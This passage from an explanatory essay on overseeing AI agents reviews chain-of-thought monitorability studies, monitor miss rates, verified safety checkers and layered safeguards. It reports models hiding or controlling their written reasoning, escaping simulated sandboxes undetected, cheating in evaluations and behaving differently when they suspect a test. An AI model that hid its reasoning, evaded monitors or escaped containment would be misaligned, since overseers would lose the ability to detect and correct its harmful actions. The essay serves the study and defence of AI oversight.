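In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, Guan and colleagues found that monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. They also found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can therefore match a larger one's abilities while being easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power overall.

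Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work:

- The model writes its reasoning down, and has to do so to solve complex problems.
- People can read the text.
- The text reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
- The monitor catches harmful behaviour by reading it.
- The text reveals more than the actions alone.

The monitor depends on these conditions much as the tank's proof depends on a working level sensor. A developer can violate these conditions by changing the agent, even if the monitor stays the same.

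In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. They measured, among other things, how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at controlling the content of their written reasoning, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by telling the models to do it, so the result doesn't show how often they do it in ordinary use.

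In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models which predict ordinary text better after their first stage of training can also solve more without writing their reasoning down. Some changes to a model's internal design also increase how much it can solve this way. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call both abilities, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what is written, imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model may be able to hide its reasoning and never do so. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

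These findings have changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning and got worse at it with more training after the first stage. Davies and Bearman note that by September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than its predecessors. A monitor that worked well on an older agent therefore needs to be tested again on a newer one.

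Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. The obvious method, penalising a model whenever its reasoning looks bad to the monitor, can teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that doesn't use a monitor. It rewards reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's output, meaning that reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict:

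I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

Here C is the reasoning, Y is the output, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If a model answers yes and no equally often, a reader who hasn't seen its reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. Reasoning that always makes the answer clear removes that bit, and irrelevant reasoning removes none of it.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. That is encouraging, but text can predict a model's answer well without showing how the model reached it. An argument written after the model has already picked its answer also scores highly.

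### What error rates have developers published?

The review-load example depends on two error rates, and published figures for monitors in daily use are scarce. Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose. All three publish some results on how well monitors detect harmful behaviour, but they use different tests and settings, so the results are not directly comparable.

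Davies and Bearman want developers to report the share of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses and any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use. None of their five proposed disclosures specifically asks for a false-positive rate. Without that rate, a low miss rate means little, because a monitor that flagged every action would miss nothing.

AISI's tests give a partial figure. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor could see only the model's actions. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions.

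The monitor missed at least 45% of the attempts that succeeded. Its miss rate could be higher, because the 45% is a share of all attempts, including those that failed for other reasons. That total leaves out runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If the model refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an undetected escape.

It is hard to know how far such results apply outside the laboratory. In 96% of runs in another test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated, and it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. With plant detectors, the main worry is that injected faults don't resemble real ones. An AI agent may also recognise the injected fault as a test.

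Measuring a monitor's performance is difficult even in routine work. AISI, for example, uses a monitor to find models cheating in evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated its miss rate using examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower limits on the amount of cheating. The estimated miss rate may be too low, because people probably find obvious cheating more easily than subtle cheating.

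A monitor's catch rate applies only to the actions it covers. If a monitor covers 80% of the agents' harmful actions and catches 90% of those, it catches 72% overall. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident affecting Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running.

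### Keeping a verified checker on top

Some researchers would rather not rely on one AI model to judge another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

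For the tank, the world model is the equation for how the water rises and falls, the specification is the pair of level limits, and the verifier can be a theorem prover. This approach is attractive because, as in Simplex, the guarantee doesn't weaken as the AI model becomes more capable or better at deception, whereas an AI monitor may need improving whenever the model it monitors improves.

The main objection is that nobody may be able to write the specification. An agent that answers a company's email should not mislead customers, but no equation defines "mislead". Zheng and colleagues, who support verified controls, accept that specification and scale are severe problems when engineers apply formal methods directly to large AI models. They propose checking a model's outputs independently "wherever correctness can be formally specified", which leaves the rest of the model's work to other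 safeguards.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that AI models could help by drafting specifications from manuals and other documents, but warn against trusting the same models to decide whether the drafts are right. A program can check that a specification is consistent and that some system could satisfy it, but it can't detect something the engineers forgot to include, such as the cable hole at 45 cm.

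The world model raises a similar problem. A vehicle's verified controller may be proven to brake for pedestrians, but it usually depends on a neural network to recognise them. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the vehicle hits the pedestrian even though the proof still holds for the world model. Zheng and colleagues want such networks to report how uncertain they are, and to output "unknown" when conditions fall outside what engineers designed them for. The verified controller could then slow the vehicle down. This helps only if the network can detect when it is uncertain, which it also has to learn to do.

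Supporters of the approach can reply that a partial guarantee is still worth having. A company doesn't need a definition of harm to prove that an agent can't open a certain valve or send money without a signature.

### The case for layers of AI monitors

For much of what agents do, an imperfect monitor is the only check available, because people can't read a million actions a day and no proof covers those actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when harmful behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the recent decline will reverse by itself.

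Layers of safeguards also give developers several chances to notice a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining training models to behave well, isolating them in sandboxes, blocking dangerous uses and monitoring what they do. Sandboxes and blocks, if they work as intended, limit what an agent can do even when every monitor misses a problem.

The weakness of the argument is again that failures can be dependent. Three AI monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent. But if a shared misconception causes all three to miss the same 5% of harmful actions, they would together miss at least 5%. A layer that works differently, such as a fixed limit on what the agent may access, is likely to add more protection than another language model.

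A company can use both approaches on the same agent. Suppose an agent pays invoices, and a verified gate refuses any payment that exceeds £1,000 or would take the day's total above £5,000. An AI monitor reads each invoice for signs of fraud, which nobody can specify exactly. If the agent and the monitor both fail, the company can lose at most £5,000 a day through payments, as long as every payment goes through the gate. But the gate would not stop the agent from emailing a customer's bank details to a stranger, so the company would have to depend on the monitor for that.
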